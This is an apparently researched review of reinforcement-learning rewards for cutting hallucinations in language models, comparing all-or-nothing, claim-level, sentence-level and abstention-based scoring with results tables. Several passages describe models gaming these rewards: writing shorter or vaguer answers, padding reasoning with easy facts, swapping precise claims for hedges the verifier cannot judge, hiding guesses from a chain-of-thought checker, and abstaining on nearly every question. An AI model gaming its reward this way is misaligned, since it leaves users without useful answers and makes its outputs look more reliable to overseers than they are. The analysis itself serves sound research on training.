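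The rule for unsettled claims makes an even bigger difference. Li and colleagues found that Wikipedia supported 79.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's claims and contradicted 3.8%. If claims were independent, a 30-claim answer would have about a 0.1% chance of passing under a rule that requires support for every claim (0.796 to the power of 30), but about a 31% chance under a rule that only forbids contradictions (0.962 to the power of 30). All-or-nothing scoring of long answers is practical only with the lenient rule, which Chen, Asai and colleagues use.

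All-or-nothing scoring also gives the model an incentive to write less. Adding one more claim that is 95% likely to be right leaves the expected precision of a 95%-accurate answer unchanged, but it cuts the expected all-or-nothing reward by a twentieth. The KL penalty has to offset this. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.001, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers that rarely contained an error, and its win rate on AlpacaEval fell. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The claim in the lay summary of the 2026 version that models "can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers" is therefore true only if the penalty is strong enough.

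### Results on Qwen3

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two open reasoning models from Alibaba, and compared their reward with four alternatives. Two alternatives were offline, one using supervised fine-tuning on answers with a high VeriScore and the other using DPO on pairs of answers ranked by VeriScore. The other two used online reinforcement learning, with either VeriScore's precision or a language model's general rating of the answer as the reward. The researchers didn't try DPO with the all-or-nothing score, because many prompts produced no usable pair of a passing and a failing answer.

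The long-form tests were biographies and WildHallucinations, a set of questions about real people, places and other subjects, many of them rare. The short-form tests were PopQA, which covers subjects of varying popularity, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The last column of the table gives the win rate on AlpacaEval, adjusted so that longer answers have no advantage.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Hallucination rate, biographies | Hallucination rate, WildHallucinations | Long-form average | Short-form average | AlpacaEval win rate |
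|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.3% | 46.5% | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7% |
| DPO | 66.9% | 39.8% | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0% |
| General rating | 80.4% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore precision | 51.7% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| All-or-nothing | 45.8% | 29.2% | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

The paper gives two baselines for long answers. Before training, 76.2% of the claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies were hallucinated, and the average over biographies and WildHallucinations was 61.9%. The 39.3% reduction reported in the 2026 version is for this average, which fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. For short questions, the same version reports a 54.4% reduction, from 60.6% to 27.6%. An earlier version reported "44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers" on PopQA and GPQA, but those figures are percentage points, and the relative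 reductions are 62% and 43%.

Both online factuality rewards did far better than DPO. The gap between them on long answers is smaller than the averages suggest, since they almost tie on WildHallucinations and the all-or-nothing reward leads only on biographies. Its lead is still notable because the test used the same extraction and verification prompts as the VeriScore reward, so only the model trained on VeriScore had in effect been trained for the test. The lead was wider with Qwen3-4B, where the long-form average fell from 66.2% to 37.7% with the all-or-nothing reward and to 46.9% with VeriScore.

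After all-or-nothing training, the average biography had 13.6 claims instead of 30.0, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The improvement came mostly from the model dropping claims that were wrong or that the checker could not confirm, not from learning new facts.

Something similar happened with short questions, where the reward is 1 for a correct answer or an explicit expression of uncertainty and 0 for a wrong answer. Qwen3-8B rarely abstained before training, but afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. Accuracy on the PopQA questions it still answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, but the share of all PopQA questions it answered correctly fell from about 20% to about 18%. The model had not lost the knowledge, because when Chen, Asai and colleagues required an answer to every question, accuracy was slightly higher than before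 training. But abstaining always earns the full reward, and only the KL penalty keeps the model from doing it every time.

The two factuality rewards differed most clearly in how useful the answers remained. The AlpacaEval win rate fell from 54.7% to 53.9% with the all-or-nothing reward and to 42.2% with VeriScore. Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped the VeriScore run after 1,000 updates, instead of about 2,000, to prevent further losses on tests of usefulness. A longer run might have closed the gap in hallucinations, but only by making the answers even less useful.

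Training with the all-or-nothing reward lowered Qwen3-8B's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise formatting instructions, from 87.2% to 85.2%, while training with VeriScore raised it to 88.7%. The average over all ten benchmarks of general ability, which also cover mathematics and programming, rose from 61.6% to 62.2% with the all-or-nothing reward and fell to 59.6% with VeriScore.

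### Why partial credit did worse

Chen, Asai and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that partial credit rewards changes in style. Adding ten obvious but true statements to the Tennefoss biography would raise its precision from 0.7 to 0.85 without correcting the wrong dates, while its all-or-nothing score would remain 0. Smaller changes, such as replacing a specific date with a vague period, can also raise precision slightly, and these gains accumulate over hundreds of reinforcement learning updates.

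The other explanation is verifier noise. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and a group contains eight perfectly accurate answers with 20 claims each. About five of them will lose some credit, and GRPO will train on the differences as if they were real. If the verifier rejects certain phrasings more often than others, the model will learn to avoid those phrasings. A single verdict on the whole answer gives the verifier fewer chances to make such mistakes, but each mistake takes away the entire reward. The advantage therefore depends on how the verifier works. If it checked the 20 claims one by one and required all of them to pass, 64% of perfect answers would score 0 at the same 5% error rate.

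To find out which part of the design mattered, Chen, Asai and colleagues trained with three variants:

- **VeriScore with a cut-off.** An answer earned 1 if at least half of its claims had support, and 0 otherwise. The reward was still sensitive to style, and the answers became less useful.
- **Share of claims not contradicted.** This kept the claim-by-claim check but let unsettled claims pass. The model responded with true statements that were less relevant to the prompt, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell.
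- **A rating from 0 to 10.** The same verifier read the whole answer but gave a graded score. The model learned to write in a style that the verifier tended to rate highly.

They conclude that the method works because it combines a check of the whole answer with a binary score. The results fit that conclusion, but they can't separate the benefit of strictness from the benefit of reading the answer in one pass, because none of the three scoring methods required every separately checked claim to pass. Even the variant with a cut-off, which gives a binary score, would give the Tennefoss biography full marks with three of its ten claims unsupported.

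In one of the paper's examples, all three rewards scored an answer with a factual error lower than a correct one, but fixing the error raised the general rating by only 0.1. In another, the model trained with VeriScore wrote in general terms, while the one trained with the all-or-nothing reward gave detailed, structured guidance. In a third, Qwen3-8B made false statements about Connecticut and Rhode Island when discussing states named after royalty. After all-or-nothing training, it avoided those errors and added relevant examples.

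These examples illustrate the failures, but they are few and the researchers selected them, so they can't establish how often each behaviour occurs. They also can't isolate its cause, because the two factuality rewards also differ in their evidence, their rule for unsettled claims and their length of training. The AlpacaEval scores are better evidence of frequency, but they come from a language-model judge too. If that judge rewards detail more than accuracy, as the first example suggests such judges do, the VeriScore model's lower win rate mostly reflects the detail it lost and takes little account of the errors it avoided.

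## Scoring individual sentences and claims

A response-level reward gives a whole answer one score, and GRPO uses that score to compute a single advantage that it applies to every token. A 300-word answer has roughly 400 tokens and perhaps fifteen sentences. If two of the sentences are false but the answer still scores above its group's average, the update makes the false sentences more likely along with the true ones. If the answer scores below the average, the update makes its thirteen true sentences less likely.

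A model can eventually learn to avoid false sentences from a single score for each answer. A false sentence lowers the precision of every answer that contains it, so it appears more often in low-scoring answers than in high-scoring ones. But each score also depends on the verdicts on all the other sentences, so the model needs many samples to learn about any one of them. A dense reward scores sentences, claims or tokens separately, so each verdict mainly affects the text it is about.

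Suppose a model writes this about the invented botanist:

> Orla Tennefoss was a Norwegian botanist. She was born in Bergen in 1891. She studied in Copenhagen.

Only the birth year is wrong. Suppose also that the other answers in the group are worse, so this one has an advantage of +0.45. The table shows the advantage each part of the text receives under a response-level reward and under two simple dense rewards, which make the advantage negative for text the verifier rejects.

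| Text | One score for the answer | One score per sentence | One score per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Orla Tennefoss was a Norwegian botanist." | +0.45 | +0.45 | +0.45 |
| "She was born in Bergen" | +0.45 | −0.45 | +0.45 |
| "in 1891." | +0.45 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| "She studied in Copenhagen." | +0.45 | +0.45 | +0.45 |

The response-level reward reinforces the wrong year. Scoring by sentence prevents this but also discourages the correct birthplace in the same sentence. Only scoring by claim penalizes the year alone.

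### Separate rewards for separate errors

Dense rewards for factual errors date back at least to *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023). Annotators marked errors in answers that a small model, T5-large, wrote from supplied passages. They seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed fairly well on whether a sentence contained a false statement. Wu and colleagues therefore trained three reward models, each scoring a length of text that people could label consistently. The first checks each stretch of text between commas or semicolons for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence. The second checks each sentence for false or unverifiable facts. Both give +1 for clean text and −1 for an error. The third scores the whole answer for completeness.

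Each score goes to the last token of the text it covers. Wu and colleagues train with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), in which a second model predicts the reward still to come at each point in an answer. A token's advantage depends on how the later rewards compare with that prediction. A penalty at the end of the botanist's second sentence therefore lowers the advantage of tokens in that sentence and, to a lesser degree, of those before it, but doesn't affect tokens in the third sentence.

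"Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training" includes an experiment on toxic language, which is its cleanest test of whether more frequent scoring helps. It trained GPT-2 with an existing toxicity classifier, which scored either the finished text or the change in toxicity after each sentence. The average toxicity of the worst of four outputs was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the single score and 0.081 with sentence scores. Training on sentence scores also produced more fluent text than training on the single score. Both runs used the same classifier, so the improvement came from scoring each sentence instead of only the finished text.

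In the question-answering test, annotators found fewer factual errors after training with the three rewards than after RLHF on overall preferences. They also judged the answers more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%. This result is harder to interpret because the two methods used different labels as well as different reward densities. The completeness model picked the better answer in 70.9% of pairs, while the overall preference model did so in 57.2%, not far above chance. Some of the gain may come from asking people narrower questions.

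### A sentence-level term in offline training

DPO is hard to apply to individual sentences because it needs a better and a worse version of the same text, and two sampled answers soon differ too much to compare sentence by sentence. *FactAlign* instead uses Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a good or bad label for each example.

It applies KTO at two levels. A whole answer counts as good if its F1@100, which combines precision with recall out of 100 facts, exceeds 0.75. A sentence counts as good only if the evidence supports every claim in it, and training treats it as a continuation of the prompt and the sentences before it. The total loss is the response-level loss plus twice the sentence-level loss. In the botanist's answer, training would raise the probability of the first and third sentences and lower the probability of the second, treating all its words alike.

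The sentence-level term improved results in a test on Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model. The table shows scores after one round of training. Both trained versions used the same data.

| Gemma-2B | F1@100 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 61.7% | 77.4% |
| Response-level loss only | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| Response-level and sentence-level loss | 77.1% | 78.4% |

With only the response-level loss, the model covered more facts but became less accurate. Adding the sentence-level term restored precision but sometimes made training unstable, which the researchers attribute to having far less factual data than general preference data. After three rounds, each adding newly sampled answers, F1@100 reached 86.5% and precision 79.6%. Claims per answer had doubled from 67 to 135, so most of the gain came from writing more. Amatya and colleagues found a gain in the released model but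 none when they retrained it without the general preference data.

### Sending verdicts back to the tokens

*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) brought claim-level verdicts into online reinforcement learning. The model being trained checks its own answers. It splits each sentence into claims, compares them with retrieved Wikipedia passages, and labels each one correct, hedged correct, vague, hedged wrong, or wrong. It also rates how informative each claim is, from 1 to 5.

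The program then has to find the claim in the original text, even though the extractor may have rewritten it as "Orla Tennefoss was born in 1891". Wen and colleagues look for the longest sequence that the claim and the sentence share in the same order, allowing gaps. Here that is "was born in 1891", so the penalty applies to the year. More informative claims carry larger penalties, so a wrong central fact is penalized more than a wrong aside. A separate reward for informative sentences discourages refusals and very short answers, but each additional claim in a sentence adds less to it.

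The table shows results for biographies, measured with FActScore.

| Model | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Prompts answered | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 12.5 | 84% | 48.7% |
| After training | 17.3 | 11.0 | 79% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.9 | 23.1 | 73% | 46.7% |
| After training | 17.5 | 15.5 | 59% | 52.3% |

Both models became more accurate, but Qwen in particular also declined to answer many more prompts despite the informativeness reward. Llama's average precision across biographies and two sets of questions rose from 63.9% to 68.6%, compared with 64.5% for DPO on ranked answers, the approach used in FactTune. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of token-level feedback, because the DPO model also trained offline and without the informativeness reward.

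### Scoring the steps of a reasoning chain

Work in 2025 moved dense rewards from answers to the reasoning that precedes them. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, May 2025), an early version of *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, proposed Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO). FSPO trains a model on questions that come with Wikipedia passages. A verifier scores each sentence of the reasoning +1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it, and 0 if they do neither. Connecting phrases such as "Wait" also get 0. The total reward is the answer score (1 or 0) plus the average sentence score.

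GRPO converts this reward into an advantage A as usual, and FSPO then adjusts it sentence by sentence:

- supported sentence: +|A|
- contradicted sentence: −|A|
- neutral sentence: A, unchanged

The adjustment encourages true steps even in an output that scored below its group's average, and discourages false steps in one that scored above it. It can also encourage reasoning that led to a wrong answer as much as reasoning that led to the right one. Suppose a group has four outputs, two with the right final answer and two with the wrong one, and every reasoning sentence is supported. The rewards are 2, 2, 1 and 1, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. After the adjustment, all the reasoning gets +1.

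Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B with FSPO on 2,000 factual questions and with ordinary GRPO on about 8,500 mathematics problems. After this training, the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 38.2% to 58.4%. Accuracy at telling correct answers from hallucinated ones on HaluEval-QA rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. FSPO also beat GRPO with an answer reward alone, and GRPO with the averaged sentence scores but no adjustment of individual tokens. Training on 4,000 or 8,000 factual questions gave worse results on HaluEval-QA than training on 2,000.

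#### The variance theorem

Li and Ng support the method with a theorem about rewards that are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A training update depends on the reward times a gradient, the direction in which to change the model's numbers to make the sampled answer more likely. If the model answers correctly with probability p, this product is zero the rest of the time. Its variance is therefore about

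p(1 − p) × (length of the gradient for the correct answer)²

The p(1 − p) term in the variance formula is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as p does, so taken literally, the formula contradicts Li and Ng's conclusion that variance is extremely high when p is small. The variance relative to the square of the average update, (1 − p)/p, does grow as p shrinks, from 1 at p = 0.5 to 99 at p = 0.01. Their proof shows this weaker point, that the updates are usually zero and occasionally large.

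The proof also assumes a single correct answer, one sampled output at a time, and no subtraction of an average reward. GRPO samples a group and subtracts its mean reward, so wrong answers affect the update when another answer in the group is right. But the problem remains on hard questions. If p is 0.01, a group of eight contains no correct answer 92% of the time, and the answer reward then contributes nothing to the update.

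The theorem describes noisy learning in general and doesn't show that the noise produces false statements. Li and Ng link the two by also arguing that a model must keep trying varied answers to find a correct one, and that a model that always gives the same wrong answer gets no signal to change. They argue that sentence scores solve the second problem because tokens in a supported or contradicted sentence always receive a nonzero advantage. But under their rule, if every output in a group earns the same total reward, A is zero, and changing its sign leaves it at zero.

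### Checking the chain of thought

A chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, often contains guesses that the model later abandons. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, a December 2025 paper from Peking University and Xiaomi, tested whether checking the chain helps with long answers. It still gave each output one score, but compared three choices of text to check: every claim in the chain, only the final answer, or the model's summary of its reasoning. The main part of the reward was all-or-nothing, with 1 only if every claim had support. Small penalties were subtracted for formatting errors and lack of information.

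Full checking improved results on FACTS Grounding, which asks questions about supplied documents, but worsened them on LongFact, a set of open questions. The researchers suggest, without testing it separately, that the checker treated tentative or self-corrected steps as final claims. If a model wrote "Perhaps she was born in 1891. No, it was 1894", the checker would count a false claim even though the chain ends correctly. Under all-or-nothing scoring, one abandoned guess like this can lose the model the entire reward. This explanation would also fit the difference between the benchmarks, since a model can copy facts from a supplied document but has to try out possibilities when it works from memory.

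They chose the summary version as a compromise, but it didn't consistently outperform the other two in their results. The table shows the share of FACTS Grounding answers with no unsupported claims and the share of correct claims in FActScore biographies.

| Model and training | FACTS Grounding | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 47.1% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, answer only | 82.4% | 52.2% |
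| Qwen3-4B, answer and summary | 79.4% | 75.7% |
| MiMo-7B, untrained | 35.0% | 19.1% |
| MiMo-7B, answer only | 82.3% | 32.7% |
| MiMo-7B, answer and summary | 79.4% | 27.2% |

Ignoring the chain worked slightly better for both models on supplied documents. On biographies, adding the summary doubled Qwen's gain but reduced MiMo's, though the test had only 100 prompts.

### Discounting unreliable verdicts

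*FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, submitted August 2026) returns to scoring the reasoning itself. It addresses two faults in sentence-level scoring: a sentence may mix true and false claims, and the verifier may be wrong.

GPT-4o splits each sentence of the reasoning into claims and identifies the tokens each claim came from. A program checks these matches for problems such as repeated names and drops any claim it can't locate. About 98% of claims had a match during training. A verifier then compares each claim with the supplied Wikipedia passages, and the program converts the verifier's score to a number r between −1 (no support) and +1 (full support).

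To judge whether r is reliable, FARCA removes the evidence sentence most similar to the claim and runs the verifier again. If the score hardly changes, the verdict probably didn't rest on that evidence. Xie and colleagues checked this idea on reasoning about 100 questions, with human labels and three different verifiers. All three were more accurate on the verdicts that changed most when the evidence was missing. The size of the change, Δ, sets a weight w between 0 and 1:

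w = sigmoid((Δ − 0.16) / 0.2)

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and 0.16 was the median change in a sample of the training data. The tokens of a claim then receive a blend of the ordinary advantage A and a factual one:

(1 − w) × A + w × r × |A|

In the earlier example of the botanist's wrong birth year, A is 0.45 and r is −0.8. If removing the line that gives 1894 moves r to 0, then Δ is 0.8, w is 0.96 and the tokens for "1891" get −0.33, so 1891 becomes less likely. If r moves only to −0.75, w is 0.37 and the tokens get +0.15, so 1891 still becomes slightly more likely. During training, the average weight was 0.51 and the blend reversed the sign for only about a tenth of the claims.

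The discount has a drawback that the worked example doesn't show. If an invented claim concerns something the documents never mention, no evidence sentence supports the verdict, so removing any one sentence changes little. With r = −1 and Δ = 0, w is 0.31, and an invented claim in an answer with A = 0.45 gets +0.17. FARCA therefore penalizes fabrications least when the evidence doesn't address them, as with the claim that Tennefoss taught herself Russian. Such fabrications are also hard to catch by other means.

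### Dense and response-level rewards under equal conditions

Xie and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models with several methods on the same data. The table gives their average scores (higher is better) across four factual benchmarks: SimpleQA, TruthfulQA, HaluEval-QA and the Chinese-language HalluQA. KnowRL combines the verdicts on the reasoning into one score, while FaithRL scores each step and suppresses unsupported steps.

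| Training | Where the factual score goes | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| GRPO, answer and format only | no factual score | 23.2 | 18.0 |
| KnowRL | whole output | 22.7 | 18.0 |
| FSPO | each sentence | 20.0 | 16.2 |
| FaithRL | each step | 23.6 | 18.4 |
| FARCA without token matching | each sentence | 24.4 | not tested |
| FARCA | each claim's tokens | 25.4 | 20.6 |

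FSPO did worse than GRPO with no factual reward, the reverse of what Li and Ng found. Xie and colleagues attribute this to FSPO giving one verdict to a whole sentence, even when the sentence mixes true and false claims. That can't be the whole explanation, because FARCA without token matching also spreads its signal over sentences and scored 24.4. The reliability weights also seem to matter, since setting them all to 1 lowered FARCA's score to 24.4. These differences are small. The largest drop from removing token matching, 1.84 points on HalluQA, is about eight of its 450 questions.

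The mathematics scores suggest that something other than factual credit also differed between the runs. Neither FSPO nor FARCA applies its factual reward to mathematics problems, yet on the MATH-500 test Qwen scored 36.2% with FSPO, 53.2% with GRPO on the same mixed data, and 63.2% with FARCA. GRPO trained only on mathematics reached 54.8%. FSPO's score was only slightly above the untrained model's 32.2%, although Li and Ng's own 7-billion-parameter model had doubled its score on the same test. Xie and colleagues' version of FSPO may not have trained properly, and whatever raised FARCA's mathematics score may also explain part of its lead on factual questions.

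The tests that change only the density of the reward generally favour the denser one, as with sentence scores for toxicity, FactAlign's extra loss term, token matching in FARCA, and FSPO's token adjustment in the original FSPO paper. None of these tests compares online factuality rewards on long answers. Chen, Asai and colleagues ran experiments on long answers, but all their factuality rewards gave each answer a single score, so the results don't show whether denser rewards work better there.

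### Added costs and new openings for gaming

Some dense rewards need little compute. The three reward models in Wu and colleagues' question-answering test added only about 1% to training time compared with RLHF, because they were small classifiers. FARCA, by contrast, uses GPT-4o to split the sentences of six sampled outputs per question into claims, then runs the verifier twice on every claim. Checking a full chain of thought takes even more compute, since the chain can be many times longer than the answer. FSPO and FARCA avoid searching the web only because their training questions come with evidence, which most users' questions do not.

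Scoring sentences or claims separately also gives a model more opportunities to earn reward. Under PPO the sentence scores add up, so each extra sentence judged free of errors increases the total. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward and kept the other two, answers became about three-quarters longer and the model copied large parts of the passages. FSPO and FARCA average their scores over the reasoning, so length no longer increases the reward directly. But easy true statements still raise an average, and FSPO reinforces each of them whether or not it helps to answer the question. In Xie and colleagues' runs, the share of reasoning tokens tied to a checkable claim rose early in training. They count this as broader supervision, but padding the reasoning with easy facts would also produce such a rise.

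A model can also benefit from neutral verdicts. When an answer has a positive advantage, FSPO discourages contradicted sentences but reinforces neutral ones, so replacing "born in 1891" with "born in the nineteenth century or thereabouts" can turn a penalty into a gain if the verifier no longer finds clear support or contradiction. Finer scoring also produces more verdicts, and so more verifier errors for a model to exploit. When the chain of thought is checked, a model can satisfy the checker by leaving its guesses out of the text, which would make the reasoning look more reliable without making the model less likely to guess.

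## Points for right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know"

When a question asks for a single fact, such as the year Orla Tennefoss was born, the answer has no separate sentences or claims to score. The reward then consists of the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. These three numbers determine how sure a model should be before it answers.

### The break-even confidence

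Suppose a right answer earns c points, a wrong one earns w and an abstention earns a, and the model's best answer has probability p of being right. Answering earns p × c + (1 − p) × w on average, so it beats abstaining when

p > (a − w) / (c − w)

The right-hand side is the break-even confidence. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the break-even confidence is 0, so even a guess with a 3% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Access to a search engine raises p, but guessing still scores better on average than abstaining when the search fails. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rank an abstention below an answer with some false statements.

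Adding the same number to all three rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the break-even confidence. Rewards of 1, −1 and 0 for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions therefore create the same incentive as 1, 0 and 0.5. Under standard GRPO, the two schemes also produce identical advantages, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.

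### Charging t/(1 − t) for an error

OpenAI's paper proposes choosing the break-even confidence, t, and calculating the penalty from it. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 point when t is 50%, 3 points when it is 75% and 9 points when it is 90%. (The 2025 paper prints 2 points for 75%, which doesn't fit its formula.) Kalai and colleagues show in the 2026 version that giving t points for an abstention and 0 for an error has the same effect.

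The proposal is about tests, not training rewards, and its main new idea is to state the scoring rule in the question. The right threshold depends on the use, because a made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, while a made-up weight limit for a lift could be dangerous. If the question doesn't state the threshold, whether a cautious or a bold model does better depends on the scoring rule.

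Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the stated threshold rose. With a penalty of 1 point per error, telling the model the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four overestimated their own accuracy and scored below zero, which is worse than refusing every question.

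### Five published rewards

A training reward normally builds one threshold into the model without stating it. The table applies the formula to five rewards for short questions.

| Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstain | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Peking University and Xiaomi | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 10% |
| TruthRL | 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| KnowRL | 2 | −1 | 1 | 67% |
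| Binary retrieval-augmented reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) adds two more terms. One gives 1 point for correct formatting and −1 for faulty formatting. The other is the share of facts in the reasoning that the method's evidence supports. Amatya and colleagues, who reproduced the method, describe this share as applying only to wrong answers. If so, a wrong answer whose reasoning is half supported earns −0.5 instead of −1, and the break-even confidence falls from 67% to 60%.

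Ren and colleagues tested KnowRL on 300 SimpleQA questions with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. After training, wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7% and refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. The model got about five questions right both before and after, so wrong answers fell only because it refused more often. A model that is right less than 2% of the time should refuse almost every question under any reward in the table except the right-or-wrong one, yet the trained model still attempted 59% of the questions. Ren and colleagues also trained the model with TruthRL's reward and got a similar result, 61.0% wrong and 37.7% refused. The break-even confidence describes the behaviour that earns the most reward, which a training run may not reach. The released KnowRL model comes close, refusing 93.0% of 500 SimpleQA questions in Amatya and colleagues' test.

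The Peking University and Xiaomi reward should discourage abstention unless the model is less than 10% sure of its answer. But Qwen3-4B's abstention rate on SimpleQA rose from about 27% to about 85%, while wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0% and right answers from 2.7% to 1.8%. On the easier TriviaQA questions, right answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%.

The way GRPO scales rewards may explain how such a small bonus could have such a large effect. Suppose a group contains one abstention and seven wrong answers. The abstention's advantage is about 2.6 whether it earns 0.1 or 1, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which shrinks in proportion to the bonus. On questions the model can't answer, a bonus of 0.1 therefore reinforces abstention as strongly as a full point would, if the researchers' variant of GRPO keeps that division. Their training data also included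 unanswerable mathematics problems, which teach abstention directly.

### TruthRL

Wei and colleagues released TruthRL in September 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. It trains language models with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. Llama-3.3-70B compares each answer with the known correct one.

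The model doesn't have to estimate its own confidence during training, because the group of sampled answers provides an estimate. An abstention scores above the group's average exactly when the share of right answers among the attempts is below the break-even confidence. For example, in a group with two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, the mean reward is −0.25, so the abstentions have a positive advantage. With four right and two wrong, the mean is +0.25 and abstaining becomes less likely. Wei and colleagues say that any group with an abstention and at least one right answer penalizes abstention, but this is only true if right answers outnumber wrong ones.

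They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, each with up to 50 web pages, and tested on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The baselines included ordinary fine-tuning on the known answers; R-Tuning, which uses "I don't know" as the target for any question the model got wrong in all 256 attempts; and RLKF, an earlier reinforcement learning method for teaching refusals. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG with documents.

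| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning on known answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0.0% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| RLHF | 52.7% | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| RLKF | 49.5% | 30.6% | 19.9% |
| TruthRL, right-or-wrong version | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The right-or-wrong version, which gives −1 for both errors and abstentions, was the most accurate. TruthRL was 3.7 points less accurate, but its error rate was 20.1 points lower, so it avoided more than five errors for each right answer it lost. The right-or-wrong version is better only if a right answer does more than five times as much good as a wrong answer does harm.

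The drop in right answers was larger on harder questions. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps, TruthRL got 15.0% right with documents, compared with 26.1% for the right-or-wrong version, though it also cut wrong answers from 73.7% to 15.9%. When Llama answered from memory, TruthRL turned errors into abstentions without adding knowledge. On average over the four sets, wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5% and right answers from 32.1% to 31.0%.

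These abstentions were fairly selective. When Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory, it gave similar shares of wrong answers after TruthRL (12.9%) and R-Tuning (11.3%), but almost twice as many right answers after TruthRL (18.6% against 9.8%). On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, Llama abstained 84.5% of the time after TruthRL and was wrong the other 15.5%, while the right-or-wrong version was wrong on nearly all the questions.

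Wei and colleagues rank the methods by a truthfulness score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. This score is the average of TruthRL's reward, so it favours TruthRL over methods trained for something else. TruthRL still beat the untrained model and the three fine-tuning methods when Wei and colleagues recalculated the score with half a point added or subtracted for each abstention.

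The grader also affects the threshold, because the reward depends on whether the grader accepts an answer, not on whether the answer is true. If a grader accepts only half of all right answers, a model that is right 90% of the time has a 45% chance of earning the point, so it does better to abstain under TruthRL's reward. This may be what happened when Wei and colleagues replaced the language-model grader with a simple rule-based one. The model abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got none of the others right.

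### Varying the abstention reward

Wei and colleagues also trained with abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tried four abstention rewards on two smaller models, using multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams with "I don't know" added as an option. In both studies, a right answer earned 1 and a wrong answer −1, so the break-even confidence is (1 + abstention reward)/2. The Llama results are for CRAG with documents.

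| Model | Abstention reward | Break-even confidence | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3-2B | −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0.0% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 0.3 | 65% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
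| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

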